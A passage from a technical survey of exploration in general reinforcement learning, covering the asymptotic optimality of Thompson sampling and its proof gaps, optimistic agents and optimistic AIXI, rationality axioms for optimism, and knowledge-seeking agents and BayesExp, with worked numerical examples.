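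If the predictions of μ and ρ differ by d under π∗(ν), they differ by at least w_min² · d under π_T. Under π_T, both are within β · w_min² of the mixture's predictions, so they differ from each other by less than 2β · w_min². Hence d is less than 2β.

With w_min = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the forecasts of μ and ρ must agree to within two parts in a million before this step applies. The proof does not bound how long that takes, and w_min depends on the history, which is one reason the theorem gives no convergence rate.

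### Step 4: the drawn policy is nearly optimal

The forecasts of μ and ρ now differ by less than 2β over the horizon, under the optimal policy for μ as well as under the one for ρ. Rewards beyond the horizon add at most εₜ, which is below β by this time. So the value of either policy differs by less than 3β between μ and ρ, and therefore

V∗(μ) = V(π∗(μ), μ) < V(π∗(μ), ρ) + 3β ≤ V(π∗(ρ), ρ) + 3β < V(π∗(ρ), μ) + 6β

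The middle inequality holds because π∗(ρ) is the best policy in ρ. In ρ, this policy would earn almost as much as the best policy for μ earns in μ. The agent follows π∗(ρ) in μ, where it earns almost as much as it would in ρ.

The conditions of the first two steps fail with probability at most δ, the draw falls outside the finite set with probability at most δ, and the drawn environment disagrees with the mixture with probability at most 4δ. So with probability at least 1 − 6δ, none of these failures occurs and the gap is below 6β. For β = δ = 0.01, the gap is below 0.06 with probability at least 94%. Since β and δ can be arbitrarily small, the gap goes to zero in probability and hence also in mean.

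### Two wasted moves, infinitely often

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with an example they developed with Stuart Armstrong. In the environment ν_∞, an agent at home can stay, for a reward of 1/2, or go out to a halfway point, for a reward of 0. From there, it can turn back and get home in one step, or go further and get home in two, with a reward of 0 for each step. The best policy is always to stay home.

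For each k there is also an environment ν_k, which is identical to ν_∞ until step k. From then on, going out twice in a row leads to a higher reward and becomes the best policy.

Suppose ν_∞ is the true environment. At any time t, the environments ν_k with k > t fit everything the agent has seen, so their weights are at least as high as in the prior. The agent has a constant chance of drawing one of them until it makes the double move, so it eventually makes that move. The result rules out every ν_k whose path should have been open by then, but infinitely many with a later k remain. The agent therefore makes the double move infinitely often with probability one.

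At the halfway point the best policy is to turn back, which has a value of γ/2. An agent that had drawn ν_∞ would never have gone out, so this agent must have drawn some ν_k. Since it is committed to that draw, it goes further, for a value of at most γ²/2. The gap is at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and it returns to this size infinitely often.

These excursions can be extremely rare. Suppose ν_∞ has prior weight 1/2 and each ν_k has prior weight 2^(−k−1). After a failed test at step 10, the other environments that are still possible have a total weight of 1/1,025, so the agent makes about a thousand draws before the next test. After that test, their weight is so small that the following one is astronomically far away. The probability that the agent is at the halfway point at a given late step goes to zero, so the example is consistent with optimality in mean.

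If the agent drew a new environment at every step, it would almost always turn back at the halfway point. After the test at step 10, it would go further with probability only 1/1,025, and the gap there would shrink accordingly. Leike and colleagues expect that Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step can be strongly optimal under strong assumptions on the discount function, but do not prove it. Leike adds that such an agent would be very inefficient in practice.

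### A gap in the proof late in the horizon

Step 3 of the proof also has a problem, which shows up at the halfway point. The factor w_min² depends on the assumption that at step t the agent may be following the optimal policy of any environment in the finite set. This is true when the agent draws an environment, but later in the horizon its actions may have ruled out some of these policies, just as going out rules out the optimal policy for ν_∞.

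In that example the harm is small because the agent rarely goes out. But the loss can also persist. Take γ = 0.9, εₜ = 1/t and a class with only two environments, μ and ρ. The steps at which the agent draws follow from the algorithm, so an environment's rewards can depend on them. Let t be the step of a draw, and let b = 5 · t^(−3/4), a bonus that shrinks from draw to draw. (During the first few draws, while b would be too large, all rewards are 1/2.)

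| Situation | Expected reward in μ | Expected reward in ρ |
|---|---|---|
| First step after the draw, going right | 1/2 + b | 1/2 |
| First step after the draw, going left | 1/2 | 1/2 + b |
| Last quarter of the horizon, after going left: pressing a button | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first reward is either 0 or 1, with the probabilities that the table implies, and the other rewards are certain.

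In μ, the best policy is to go right. At step 10,000, for example, the horizon is 88 steps and b is 0.005, so going right adds 0.1 · 0.005 = 0.0005 to the value. Going left and pressing the button for the last 22 steps would add only 0.00043, because those steps are heavily discounted. In ρ, the best policy is to go left and never press the button. So whichever environment the agent draws, it never presses the button or learns what it does.

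Only the first reward after each draw distinguishes μ from ρ, and the difference b shrinks so fast that its squares have a finite sum. This is too little evidence to rule out ρ, so its weight converges to a positive number. If μ is the true environment, the agent keeps drawing ρ in a fixed share of cases. Each time, it then earns 1/2 per step for the last quarter of the horizon when it could earn 1. Neither the expected gap at those steps nor the time average of the gap goes to zero, so the theorem does not hold for every countable class.

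The proof is valid at every step s where the agent draws an environment. At a later step t before the next draw, the expected gap is at most Γₛ/Γₜ times the gap at s, because the best policy at s could have included a switch to better behaviour at t. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the factor ten steps after a draw is 2.9. The expected gap therefore also goes to zero any fixed number of steps after the latest draw, and convergence is in doubt only towards the end of the horizons as they grow longer.

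A richer class can remove the problem. The class of all computable environments also contains one in which going left earns the bonus and the button gives a reward of 1. An agent that draws this environment goes left, presses the button and refutes ρ. The example therefore shows only that a proof has to use more than the fact that the class is countable, not that Thompson sampling fails in the class of all computable environments. Leike and colleagues do not discuss this case. Later work, including the results on regret and on play among several Thompson samplers covered in later sections, relies on the theorem in its original form.

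### Is the agent weakly optimal?

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal . Leike's thesis, which appeared later in 2016, leaves it open too.

Three years later, however, Cohen and colleagues wrote in their paper on Inq that the Thompson sampling agent had been shown to be weakly optimal in all computable environments, and they repeated this in their 2021 paper on curiosity. This claim appears to be a mistake. Both papers cite only the 2016 paper for it, which contains no such proof, and optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a thesis by a co-author of both papers, describes Thompson sampling as optimal in mean and uses the word "weak" only for BayesExp. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also claims only optimality in mean.

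The statement is also false without a condition on the discount function. A counterexample uses γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), for which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and replaces the double move of the earlier example with a long corridor. An agent that enters at step t walks without reward until step 1.5t. In ν_k, if the path is open, it then earns 1 at every step, so entering is worth 2/3 and staying at home is worth 1/2. In the true environment, there is no reward at the end of the corridor.

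As before, the agent draws some untested ν_k infinitely often, and each time it walks the whole corridor. By the end, the walk makes up a third of the agent's life so far. The gap falls from about 1/6 at the start of the corridor to zero at the end, so even if the agent had made no earlier mistakes, its average gap over its life would be about 1/36 after the walk. Since this happens infinitely often, the average gap doesn't converge to zero, and the agent isn't weakly optimal. The argument also works in the class of all computable environments, since that class contains every ν_k. Leike reports that Lattimore had already proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in that class when the horizon grows this fast.

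For horizons that grow more slowly, including those of geometric discounting, the button example shows that weak optimality can fail in a small class. Whether it holds in the class of all computable environments still seems to be open.

### Uncountable classes and recent extensions

Many practical models have a continuous parameter. Suppose an arm wins with an unknown probability θ and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The event "the long-run share of wins is exactly θ" has probability one in the true environment but probability zero under the mixture. This violates the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so step 2 of the proof fails. Step 3 also fails, because the agent practically never draws the same environment twice and there is no positive w_min.

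This limit comes from the proof and may not apply to the agent. Thompson sampling achieves the best possible growth of regret in ordinary bandits with continuous parameters, where the proofs can use the fact that nearby values of θ give nearly the same predictions. Leike and colleagues left a general result for uncountable classes to future research.

The recent paper *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* extends Thompson sampling to environments that a program can simulate with the help of a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. This class can contain other agents as complex as the Thompson sampler itself. The paper also points out that the prior weights must add up to exactly 1. The simplicity-based priors common in work on AIXI often add up to less, so a draw from such a prior can fail to produce any environment, leaving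 the agent's next action undefined.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes a related approach rather than extending Thompson sampling. Its agents predict the values of their own actions and usually take the one with the highest prediction, but explore with a small probability ε. The guarantee is therefore weaker, and such an agent becomes optimal only up to an error that depends on ε.

### Exploration along optimal policies only

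Every action a Thompson-sampling agent takes is optimal in some environment that it considers possible, so it never takes an action merely to learn from it. Leike and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent does not waste time on parts of the world that it already knows to be poor in reward. The agent does not learn to predict the results of every policy, nor does it need to.

The disadvantage appears when no environment's optimal policy would collect the most useful information. Suppose one of 1,000 levers gives a reward of 1, the rest give nothing, and a sign that takes one step to read names the right lever. In each of the 1,000 possible environments, the best policy is to pull the right lever at once, so no sampled environment leads the agent to read the sign. Instead, it tries about 500 levers on average, spending a whole horizon on each. Leike and colleagues cite a similar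 result by Lattimore and Szepesvári for linear bandits, in which the arms share parameters, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. The most efficient strategy there includes pulling arms that the agent already knows to be inferior, which Thompson sampling hardly ever does. Optimistic agents have the same weakness.

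## Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent acts on the hypothesis under which it could get the most reward. With the 1,000 levers, it assumes that the first lever gives a reward, because it could then get 1 at every step from now on. If that lever gives nothing, the agent assumes that the second one gives a reward. It never reads the sign, because that would delay the reward by a step.

Optimism was already a common way to explore Markov decision processes. An algorithm such as UCRL keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and plans with the most favourable values in those ranges. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, extended the idea to environments of any kind, restricting only the size of the class of environments. Their longer article *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also covers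 infinite classes and argues that optimism is rational.

### A finite class of deterministic environments

Suppose that the class M contains finitely many deterministic environments, including the true environment μ, and that discounting is geometric. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Among the environments that fit the history, find the one with the highest optimal value, ν∗, and an optimal policy π∗ for it.
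2. Follow π∗ until an observation or reward contradicts ν∗.
3. Discard every environment that the history contradicts, and return to step 1.

The optimistic agent's choice does not depend on the prior. In the example with a safe and an unknown option, it tries the unknown option at the first step, however unlikely the good case is. If the reward is 0, it returns to the safe option, having lost 0.5 units. The Thompson-sampling agent lost 22 units in the same situation because it acted on the same sampled environment for a whole horizon.

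Each contradiction removes at least one environment and never removes μ, so there are at most |M| − 1 contradictions. After the last one, the agent follows π∗ for ever and receives exactly the rewards that ν∗ predicts. Since μ is still in the class and ν∗ has the highest optimal value,

V(π∗, μ, h) = V(π∗, ν∗, h) = V∗(ν∗, h) ≥ V∗(μ, h)

No policy can have a value above V∗(μ, h), so from some step on the agent acts optimally and the gap between its value and V∗(μ, h) is exactly zero.

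The hypothesis ν∗ may still be false. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, the optimistic agent can stay wrong forever about what lies behind a door it never opens. But it can keep choosing the left door only if that door actually gives at least as much as the right door.

This argument requires ν∗ to keep the highest optimal value until the evidence contradicts it. To see that it does, suppose another environment that fits the history had a higher optimal value at some later step. The agent's actions would have led to the same rewards so far in that environment, so a policy that took the same actions and then switched to that environment's optimal policy would have had a higher value at the start than the optimal value in ν∗. The agent would then not have chosen ν∗.

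Sunehag and Hutter call this agent *conservative*. A *liberal* agent makes a new choice at every step and may switch between equally good hypotheses. Discounting prevents it from chasing one prospect after another without ever collecting a reward. Let Wₜ be the highest unnormalised value on offer at step t. Once the contradictions have ended, Wₜ ≤ rₜ + γWₜ₊₁. If the agent never received any reward, W would grow by a factor of at least 1/γ at every step, but it cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the agent earns at least Wₜ, so the liberal agent becomes optimal too.

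### How many steps can go wrong

Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of bad steps. Their values are unnormalised and range up to 1/(1 − γ). For any ε between 0 and that maximum, the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum at no more than

(|M| − 1) · (−ln(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. To see why, take a step after which no contradiction occurs for k steps. During that time the agent receives the rewards that ν∗ predicts. All later rewards together are worth at most γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is no more than ε once k reaches ln(ε(1 − γ))/ln γ. So a step can be bad only if a contradiction follows within about that many steps.

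For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 99 · 4.605/0.1, or about 4,560 steps. Here ε is 1% of the maximum value of 10, a normalised gap of 0.01. The effective horizon for this gap is 44 steps, so 99 contradictions at 44 steps each give 4,356 steps. The formula gives a slightly higher result because it replaces −ln γ with the smaller number 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and the same normalised gap, the bound is ten times as high.

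The errors can come late. If ν∗ differs from μ only after a million steps, the agent gets no evidence against ν∗ until then. An agent in a trap also makes no further errors by this count.

### Laws

A bound proportional to |M| is the best possible in general. With 1,000 levers and no sign showing which one works, any agent may have to try 999 wrong levers. But for many classes the bound is far too high, because a single observation can rule out many environments.

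To take account of this, Sunehag and Hutter describe environments as combinations of *laws*. A law is a partial hypothesis that uses the history and the next action to predict only some features of the next observation. A set of laws defines an environment if, in every situation, each feature is predicted by at least one law and no two laws contradict each other.

Their example is an environment in which each binary feature always has the same value. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. Each environment consists of 20 of these laws, one per feature.

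If the evidence contradicts an environment, it contradicts at least one of that environment's laws, and therefore every other environment that contains the law. The evidence never contradicts the laws of the true environment. If l is the smallest number of laws that make up a complete environment, the evidence can therefore contradict at most |T| − l of the |T| laws, and this number replaces |M| − 1 in the bound. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound drops from about 48 million steps to about 921 (20 · 46.05).

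The agent's actions make no difference in this example, but the same numbers apply to a machine with 20 buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 either always or never. Each law predicts the reward for one button and nothing else. The agent presses a new button whenever the last one fails, so after at most 20 presses it has found a button that gives reward or learned that there is none. Using laws changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour, because discarding a law amounts to discarding every environment that contains it.

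A second paper by Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extends the idea to stochastic environments, where the bounds again grow in proportion to the number of laws.

### Stochastic environments

In a stochastic environment, the evidence may never contradict a false hypothesis outright. Any sequence of wins and losses is possible both for an arm that wins with probability 2/3 and for one that wins with probability 1/3. The agent for finite stochastic classes therefore compares likelihoods. It permanently excludes an environment ν when

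ν(h) / (max over ν′ of ν′(h)) ≤ z

where h is the history and z is a threshold between 0 and 1. At every step, it acts on the remaining environment with the highest optimal value. It has to choose again each time because new evidence can lower a hypothesis's optimal value without leading to its exclusion.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky arm wins with probability either 2/3 (good) or 1/3 (bad). Each loss on the risky arm halves the likelihood that it is good relative to the likelihood that it is bad, and each win doubles this ratio. With z = 0.01, the agent pulls the risky arm until losses outnumber wins by 7, since 2⁻⁷ = 1/128 is the first power of 1/2 below 0.01. If the arm is bad, this takes 21 pulls on average and yields an average of 21 · 1/6 = 3.5 less reward than the safe arm would.

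Even if the arm is good, there is a 1/128 probability that losses will at some point outnumber wins by 7. The agent then excludes the true environment and chooses the safe option forever, earning on average 1/6 less reward per step than the good arm would give.

Because the agent may exclude the true environment μ, the theorem of Sunehag and Hutter guarantees only with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1) that the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value converges to zero. For each false environment ν, the ratio ν(h)/μ(h) is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so it reaches 1/z with probability at most z. The probability that the agent ever excludes μ is therefore at most z(|M| − 1), the sum of these bounds over the |M| − 1 false environments.

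With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. Lowering the threshold z requires relatively few extra pulls. In the two-armed example, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the required lead from 7 losses to 14 and the average number of pulls from 21 to 42. But any fixed z leaves some chance of permanent failure, and in this example the agent narrowly fails to meet any of the four definitions of asymptotic optimality.

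The rest of the proof uses a theorem by Hutter (2009), which extends the result of Blackwell and Dubins. With probability one, either the likelihood of ν relative to μ goes to zero, in which case the agent eventually excludes ν, or the forecasts of ν and μ converge under the agent's policy. After some time, the agent's policy therefore has nearly the same value in all remaining environments. The agent may act on a different environment at each step, so the proof combines them into a single environment that behaves at each step like the one the agent is using. The value of the agent's policy in this combined environment is at least V∗(μ), and the policy's true value is close to its value there.

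The theorem doesn't limit the number of bad steps, but Sunehag and Hutter give a limit for an agent that maximizes only the next reward (γ = 0). This agent takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining environment. It then finds the lowest reward that any of them predicts for that action. If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, at least one is clearly wrong, and the agent records the difference between the actual reward and each prediction. It excludes an environment when its recorded errors add up to more than chance would explain.

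With high probability, the number of steps with an error above ε is then at most proportional to |M|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture a similar result for other values of γ.

The exclusion rule comes from MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), an agent that Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag proposed in 2013. MERL explores wherever the remaining environments disagree most, so it may test an option worth at most 0.3 even when another is certain to give 0.9. The optimistic agent tests only whether an option is as good as it might be, not how bad it is.

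The 2012 paper also covers some classes with continuous parameters, which the proof for Thompson sampling does not cover. The class must be compact, which implies that, for any chosen distance, some finite set of environments comes within that distance of all the others. Sunehag and Hutter measure distance by the total variation between whole futures and give Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states as an example. The example does not work, because a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 51% of the time are at the maximum distance of 1. Their long-run frequencies differ, so they can be distinguished with certainty. The 2015 article suggests using the largest difference in value instead, which is small for two such coins.

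### Optimistic AIXI

A Bayesian agent can be optimistic without excluding any environment. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, give AIXI several priors instead of one. Each prior produces its own mixture ξ, and every mixture has to give the true environment a positive weight. At each step the agent looks for the policy and the mixture that together reach

max over π and ξ of V(π, ξ, h)

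and takes the first action of that policy. With a single prior, this is the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent.

The gap converges to zero with probability one if, at every late step, at least one mixture is *optimistic*, meaning that its optimal value is at least V∗(μ, h). It need not be the same mixture each time. For a single mixture, the proof takes one line. The agent's forecasts under its own policy π converge to the truth, so at late steps

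V(π, μ, h) ≥ V(π, ξ, h) − ε = V∗(ξ, h) − ε ≥ V∗(μ, h) − ε

A Bayes-optimal agent therefore stops exploring too soon only if its mixture underrates what the true environment has to offer.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with six states in a row. The agent starts in state 1 and can stay where it is or move one state left or right at each step. State 1 gives a reward of 0, states 2 to 5 give −1, and state 6 gives +1 in environment ν₁ and −1 in ν₂. With γ = 0.9, walking to state 6 and staying there has a normalised value of 0.31 in ν₁. But an agent that considers both environments equally likely expects a value of −0.15 from walking to state 6, even after accounting for the option to walk back if the reward there is −1. Staying in state 1 has a value of 0, so the agent never leaves and never learns which environment it is in.

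Suppose we add a third environment, ν₃, in which state 6 gives a very high reward, say 10. If each environment has a weight of 1/3, the expected value of the trip is 1.97, so the agent sets out. When it arrives, the reward refutes ν₃ and also provides the evidence the agent was missing about whether ν₁ or ν₂ is true. In ν₁ the agent stays and earns 1 at every step. In ν₂ it walks back, after losing 9 units in all.

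Several priors can have the same effect without an invented reward. Suppose the agent considers only ν₁ and ν₂ but has two priors, which give ν₁ weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the first prior the trip is worth 0.22, so the agent goes.

Leike and Hutter mention optimism as one remedy for the harm that a bad prior can do to AIXI. For example, suppose an optimistic agent has both an ordinary mixture ξ and the dogmatic prior that they construct from it. The dogmatic prior only adds a risk of permanent ruin, so no policy has a higher value under it than under ξ. The highest value therefore always occurs under ξ, and the agent acts as if it had only ξ. A designer who can't decide which programming language should define simplicity can likewise use several that seem natural, such as C, Haskell and the lambda calculus.

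However, no finite set of priors makes the agent optimal in all computable environments, because its policy is deterministic and Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be optimal in all of them. So for any finite set of priors that give all these environments positive weight, all the mixtures underestimate the optimal value infinitely often in some environments.

### Countable classes

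An optimistic agent that considered every computable environment at once would never stop exploring, because some environment that fits the history always offers a nearly maximal reward. Suppose again that in the true environment going up gives 1/2 and going down gives 0. For every k, the class also contains an environment in which going down gives 1 from step k on. At step k, the agent has refuted the first k − 1 of these environments, but the next one still fits the history and has a value of 1. The agent therefore goes down at every step and earns nothing.

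Sunehag and Hutter instead give the agent a finite set of hypotheses that grows over time. The agent has a list of all environments in the class and a budget N(t) that increases without limit. It counts the steps at which its current hypotheses assign values differing by more than ε to the policy it is about to follow. Whenever this count is below N(t), it adds the next environment on the list. In an earlier paper, *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes* (2013), they argued that an agent with a limited set of explicit theories is a better model of real science than an ideal agent with a universal hypothesis class.

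Their theorem for deterministic environments concerns an agent with γ = 0 and a countable class that contains the true environment. Once the true environment is in the agent's set of hypotheses, the agent can make an error only at a step where the hypotheses disagree, and every disagreement refutes at least one of them. If the agent adds at most N(t) environments by step t, and N(t)/t goes to zero, the share of steps with errors also goes to zero, so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. With N(t) = √t, the agent in the example goes down at most 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and loses at most 50 of the 5,000 units it could have earned.

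A slower-growing budget lowers the eventual error rate but delays the inclusion of the true environment. If the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, an agent with a budget of √t doesn't include it until about step 1,000,000. A budget of t^0.9 reduces this to about 2,150 steps, but allows 251,000 disagreements in the first million steps instead of 1,000. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by adding environments only until it has included the true one, because it usually can't tell when it has.

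When γ is above zero, a new hypothesis can also change the agent's plans without a contradiction, so errors can occur shortly before an addition. Sunehag and Hutter estimate that each added environment then accounts for at most twice as many bad steps as a contradiction does in the finite case, or about 92 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If at most √t environments are added by step t, then at most about 9% of the first million steps are bad, and at most about 0.9% of the first hundred million.

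This result covers the class of all deterministic computable environments. The theorem for stochastic environments is much weaker. It requires that every environment on the list give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, and that after every history some environment on the list be optimistic. Under these assumptions, the number of errors exceeds the number of disagreements by at most a constant.

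The class of all computable stochastic environments violates the first assumption, because some of its members rule out events that others allow. A list of different mixtures over this class would satisfy the assumption, but the theorem still would not bound the number of disagreements. Each new hypothesis can start a period of disagreement of unknown length, so the fraction of bad steps need not go to zero.

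The assumption about optimism is also too weak for the conclusion. Suppose that going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1, and that the k-th environment on the list is optimistic about going down only at some step before the agent adds it to its hypotheses. Every step can then have an optimistic environment somewhere on the list. But the agent's current hypotheses always favour going up and agree on its reward, so the agent errs at every step without any disagreement. The proof works if some finite group of environments contains an optimistic one after every sufficiently long history.

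Optimistic agents have no proven guarantee for all computable stochastic environments. Sunehag and Hutter planned to look for one by excluding environments after a certain number of disagreements and lowering ε each time an environment is added. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, has such a guarantee for bounded horizons.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) later designed an optimistic version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action directly, and analysed its regret in arbitrary environments. They compared the agent with the best policy it can represent, which is a less demanding standard because that policy may be far from optimal. The agent approaches that policy's performance in time polynomial in the complexity of its representation of its situation and in the time it takes to evaluate the policy.

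### Can optimism be rational?

A common argument for Bayesian decision-making starts from bets. A bet x assigns a gain or loss to every possible outcome, and −x is the other side of the same bet. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent which obeys four simple rules about bets must act as if it had a single probability distribution. It accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive and rejects it if the expected gain is negative. Applied to whole policies, this leads to AIXI. In 2015 they weakened the rules to make room for optimism:

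| Subject | Strict rules | Weakened rules |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both | The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, never both |
| Two sides of a bet | x is acceptable exactly when −x is rejectable | If the agent rejects x, it accepts −x, but it may accept both |
| Combinations | Sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets are acceptable | The agent rejects sums and positive multiples of bets it rejects |
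| Certain results | The agent accepts a sure gain | The agent rejects a sure loss |

An agent that follows the weakened rules acts as if it had a set of probability distributions. It accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive under at least one of them. When choosing among several options, it may take the one with the highest expected gain under any distribution in the set, as optimistic AIXI does. The rules allow this choice but don't require it, since the set may contain only one distribution.

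One objection to such an agent is that it can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose its set contains two probabilities for heads, 0.4 and 0.6. It accepts a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails, because the expected gain is 0.12 if the probability of heads is 0.6. It also accepts a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1.2 on heads, because the expected gain is 0.12 if the probability of heads is 0.4. If it takes both bets on the same toss, it loses 0.2 whichever way the coin lands.

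Sunehag and Hutter reply that a reinforcement-learning agent takes one bet at a time and may see the outcome only if it accepts. A bet that loses money now can teach the agent something that helps it earn more later. This answers the objection only if the agent learns. If someone offered it these bets in turn on successive tosses of a fair coin, it would lose 0.1 per toss on average until the evidence brought its probabilities closer to 1/2.

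The same mathematics can support pessimism. If the rules for accepting and rejecting bets are swapped, the agent accepts a bet only if every distribution in its set favours it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) arrive at a pessimistic rule when they treat gaps in AIXI's predictions as complete ignorance, but add that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

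The main reason to prefer optimism is that real agents can't plan far enough ahead. The strict rules suit an agent that can optimise its plan for its entire life. If an agent plans for only one game of Pac-Man but its designer wants it to do well over a thousand games, the agent has no reason to learn something that will help only in later games, but optimism makes it explore anyway.

Sunehag and Hutter compare options whose returns lie within known ranges. An agent choosing between the ranges 0 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8 has no reason to try the first, since its best case is worse than the second's worst case. Agents with phases of pure exploration, including BayesExp, may try it because it is more uncertain, and Sunehag and Hutter call them irrational for this reason. But Sunehag and Hutter consider it reasonable to choose a range of 0.2 to 0.85 over 0.7 to 0.8, although its average is lower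 if all returns in the range are equally likely.

Whether this choice is worthwhile depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. Suppose the wide-ranging option has a fixed return that one trial reveals, and the other option gives 0.75. The trial lowers the expected return by 0.225 at that step, and the knowledge raises it by 0.0077 at every later step. By the agent's own probabilities, the trial is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.967. So if the agent plans with γ = 0.9 and the designer's γ is 0.99, optimism serves the designer better here. But an optimistic agent would also try the option if its range ended at 0.801, and then the expected loss would exceed the expected gain even with the designer's γ.

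## BayesExp: Bayes-optimal action interrupted by bursts of exploration

BayesExp acts like the Bayes-optimal agent most of the time. But when it could still learn enough about its environment, it ignores reward for a whole effective horizon and collects information instead. This means it can read a sign that shows which of 1,000 levers is the right one, purely for information. Thompson-sampling and optimistic agents don't read the sign, because in each possible environment reading it only delays the reward.

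### Information gain

The *entropy* of the posterior measures how uncertain the agent is about its environment, in bits:

Ent(h) = −Σ w(ν | h) · log₂ w(ν | h)

Entropy is zero if the agent is certain, and log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, if 1,000 levers are equally likely. The information gain over a stretch of time is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. Reading the sign gains all 9.97 bits. Pulling one lever gains only 0.011 bits on average, because it will almost certainly rule out that lever and leave 999.

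A single observation can also increase the entropy. In the two-armed example, where one arm wins with probability 2/3 and the other with 1/3, a loss on the right arm lowers the weight of "the right arm is better" from 1/2 to 1/3 and the entropy from 1 bit to 0.918. If the next pull of that arm wins, both return to their old values. The agent therefore plans with the expected gain under its mixture, which is never negative:

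G(π, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν, ξ)

Here KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is the logarithm of the ratio of ν's probability for a future to ξ's, averaged over the futures that ν and π generate. For the first pull in the two-armed example, it is 2/3 · log₂(4/3) + 1/3 · log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits in either environment, the same as the fall in entropy from 1 to 0.918.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

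Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world. It does not use rewards, so it needs no teacher to supply them. One early version sought observations it found hard to predict. In a deterministic environment this amounts to seeking information, because an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent did not know which environment it was in.

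In a stochastic environment, such an agent gets stuck watching noise. Suppose it can either watch rolls of a die that it knows to be fair or pull one of the two arms. Each roll has an entropy of 2.58 bits and each pull only 1 bit, so the agent watches the die forever and learns nothing. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) instead makes expected information gain the goal. The expected gain is zero for a roll and 0.082 bits for the first pull, so the agent pulls an arm.

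They show that this agent ignores noise and avoids inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. As Leike explains, it also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, because it never has to weigh learning against reward. A Bayes-optimal agent may never acquire this off-policy knowledge. Yet the two agents have the same structure, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, notes that an implementation has to change only the utility function.

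### When BayesExp explores

BayesExp comes from Lattimore's thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013). In the version that Leike gives, the agent has a prior over a countable class, a discount function and a decreasing sequence of positive numbers ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that tends to zero. At step t it does the following:

1. It finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps. Call this gain G∗.
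2. If G∗ is above εₜ, it follows that policy for Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
3. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

In the example with a safe option worth 0.5 and an unknown option that is good with probability 0.05, one trial of the unknown option gains 0.286 bits on average. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, the threshold falls below this gain at step 13, and BayesExp begins a 13-step burst of exploration. The first trial reveals whether the option is good. No action provides more information after that, so the agent's choices for the rest of the burst depend on how it breaks ties. If the option is bad, the agent loses between 0.5 and 6.5 units of reward. In the same example, the optimistic agent lost 0.5 units and the Thompson-sampling agent lost 22.

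Leike rejects the seemingly simpler plan of exploring until the Bayes-optimal policy is good enough and then stopping for good. To know when to stop, the agent would have to compare its policy with the best one in the true environment, which it does not know.

A path to a higher reward may also open after the switch. In Leike and colleagues' example against Thompson sampling, going out twice in a row yields the higher reward only from some unknown step k onwards, or never. Under the same prior as before, an agent whose test fails at step 10 assigns probability 1/1,025 to a later opening. A further test would gain about 0.011 bits of information. With εₜ = 1/√t, BayesExp makes that test at about step 8,000, although a Bayes-optimal agent would consider it a waste of reward.

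### Why the bursts become rare

Each burst lowers the entropy of the posterior by G∗ on average, and the steps between bursts never raise it on average. Entropy can't be negative, so the expected sum of G∗ over all bursts under the mixture is at most the entropy of the prior.

Suppose the prior has an entropy of 2 bits, γ is 0.9 and εₜ is 1/√t. Every burst in the first million steps has a G∗ above 0.001, so the expected number of bursts is at most 2,000. None lasts longer than 66 steps, so exploration takes up at most 13% of the time on average. Over the first hundred million steps, the same calculation gives at most 1.8%. These limits apply to averages over the agent's prior. In a particular environment μ, they can be higher by a factor of up to 1/w(μ).

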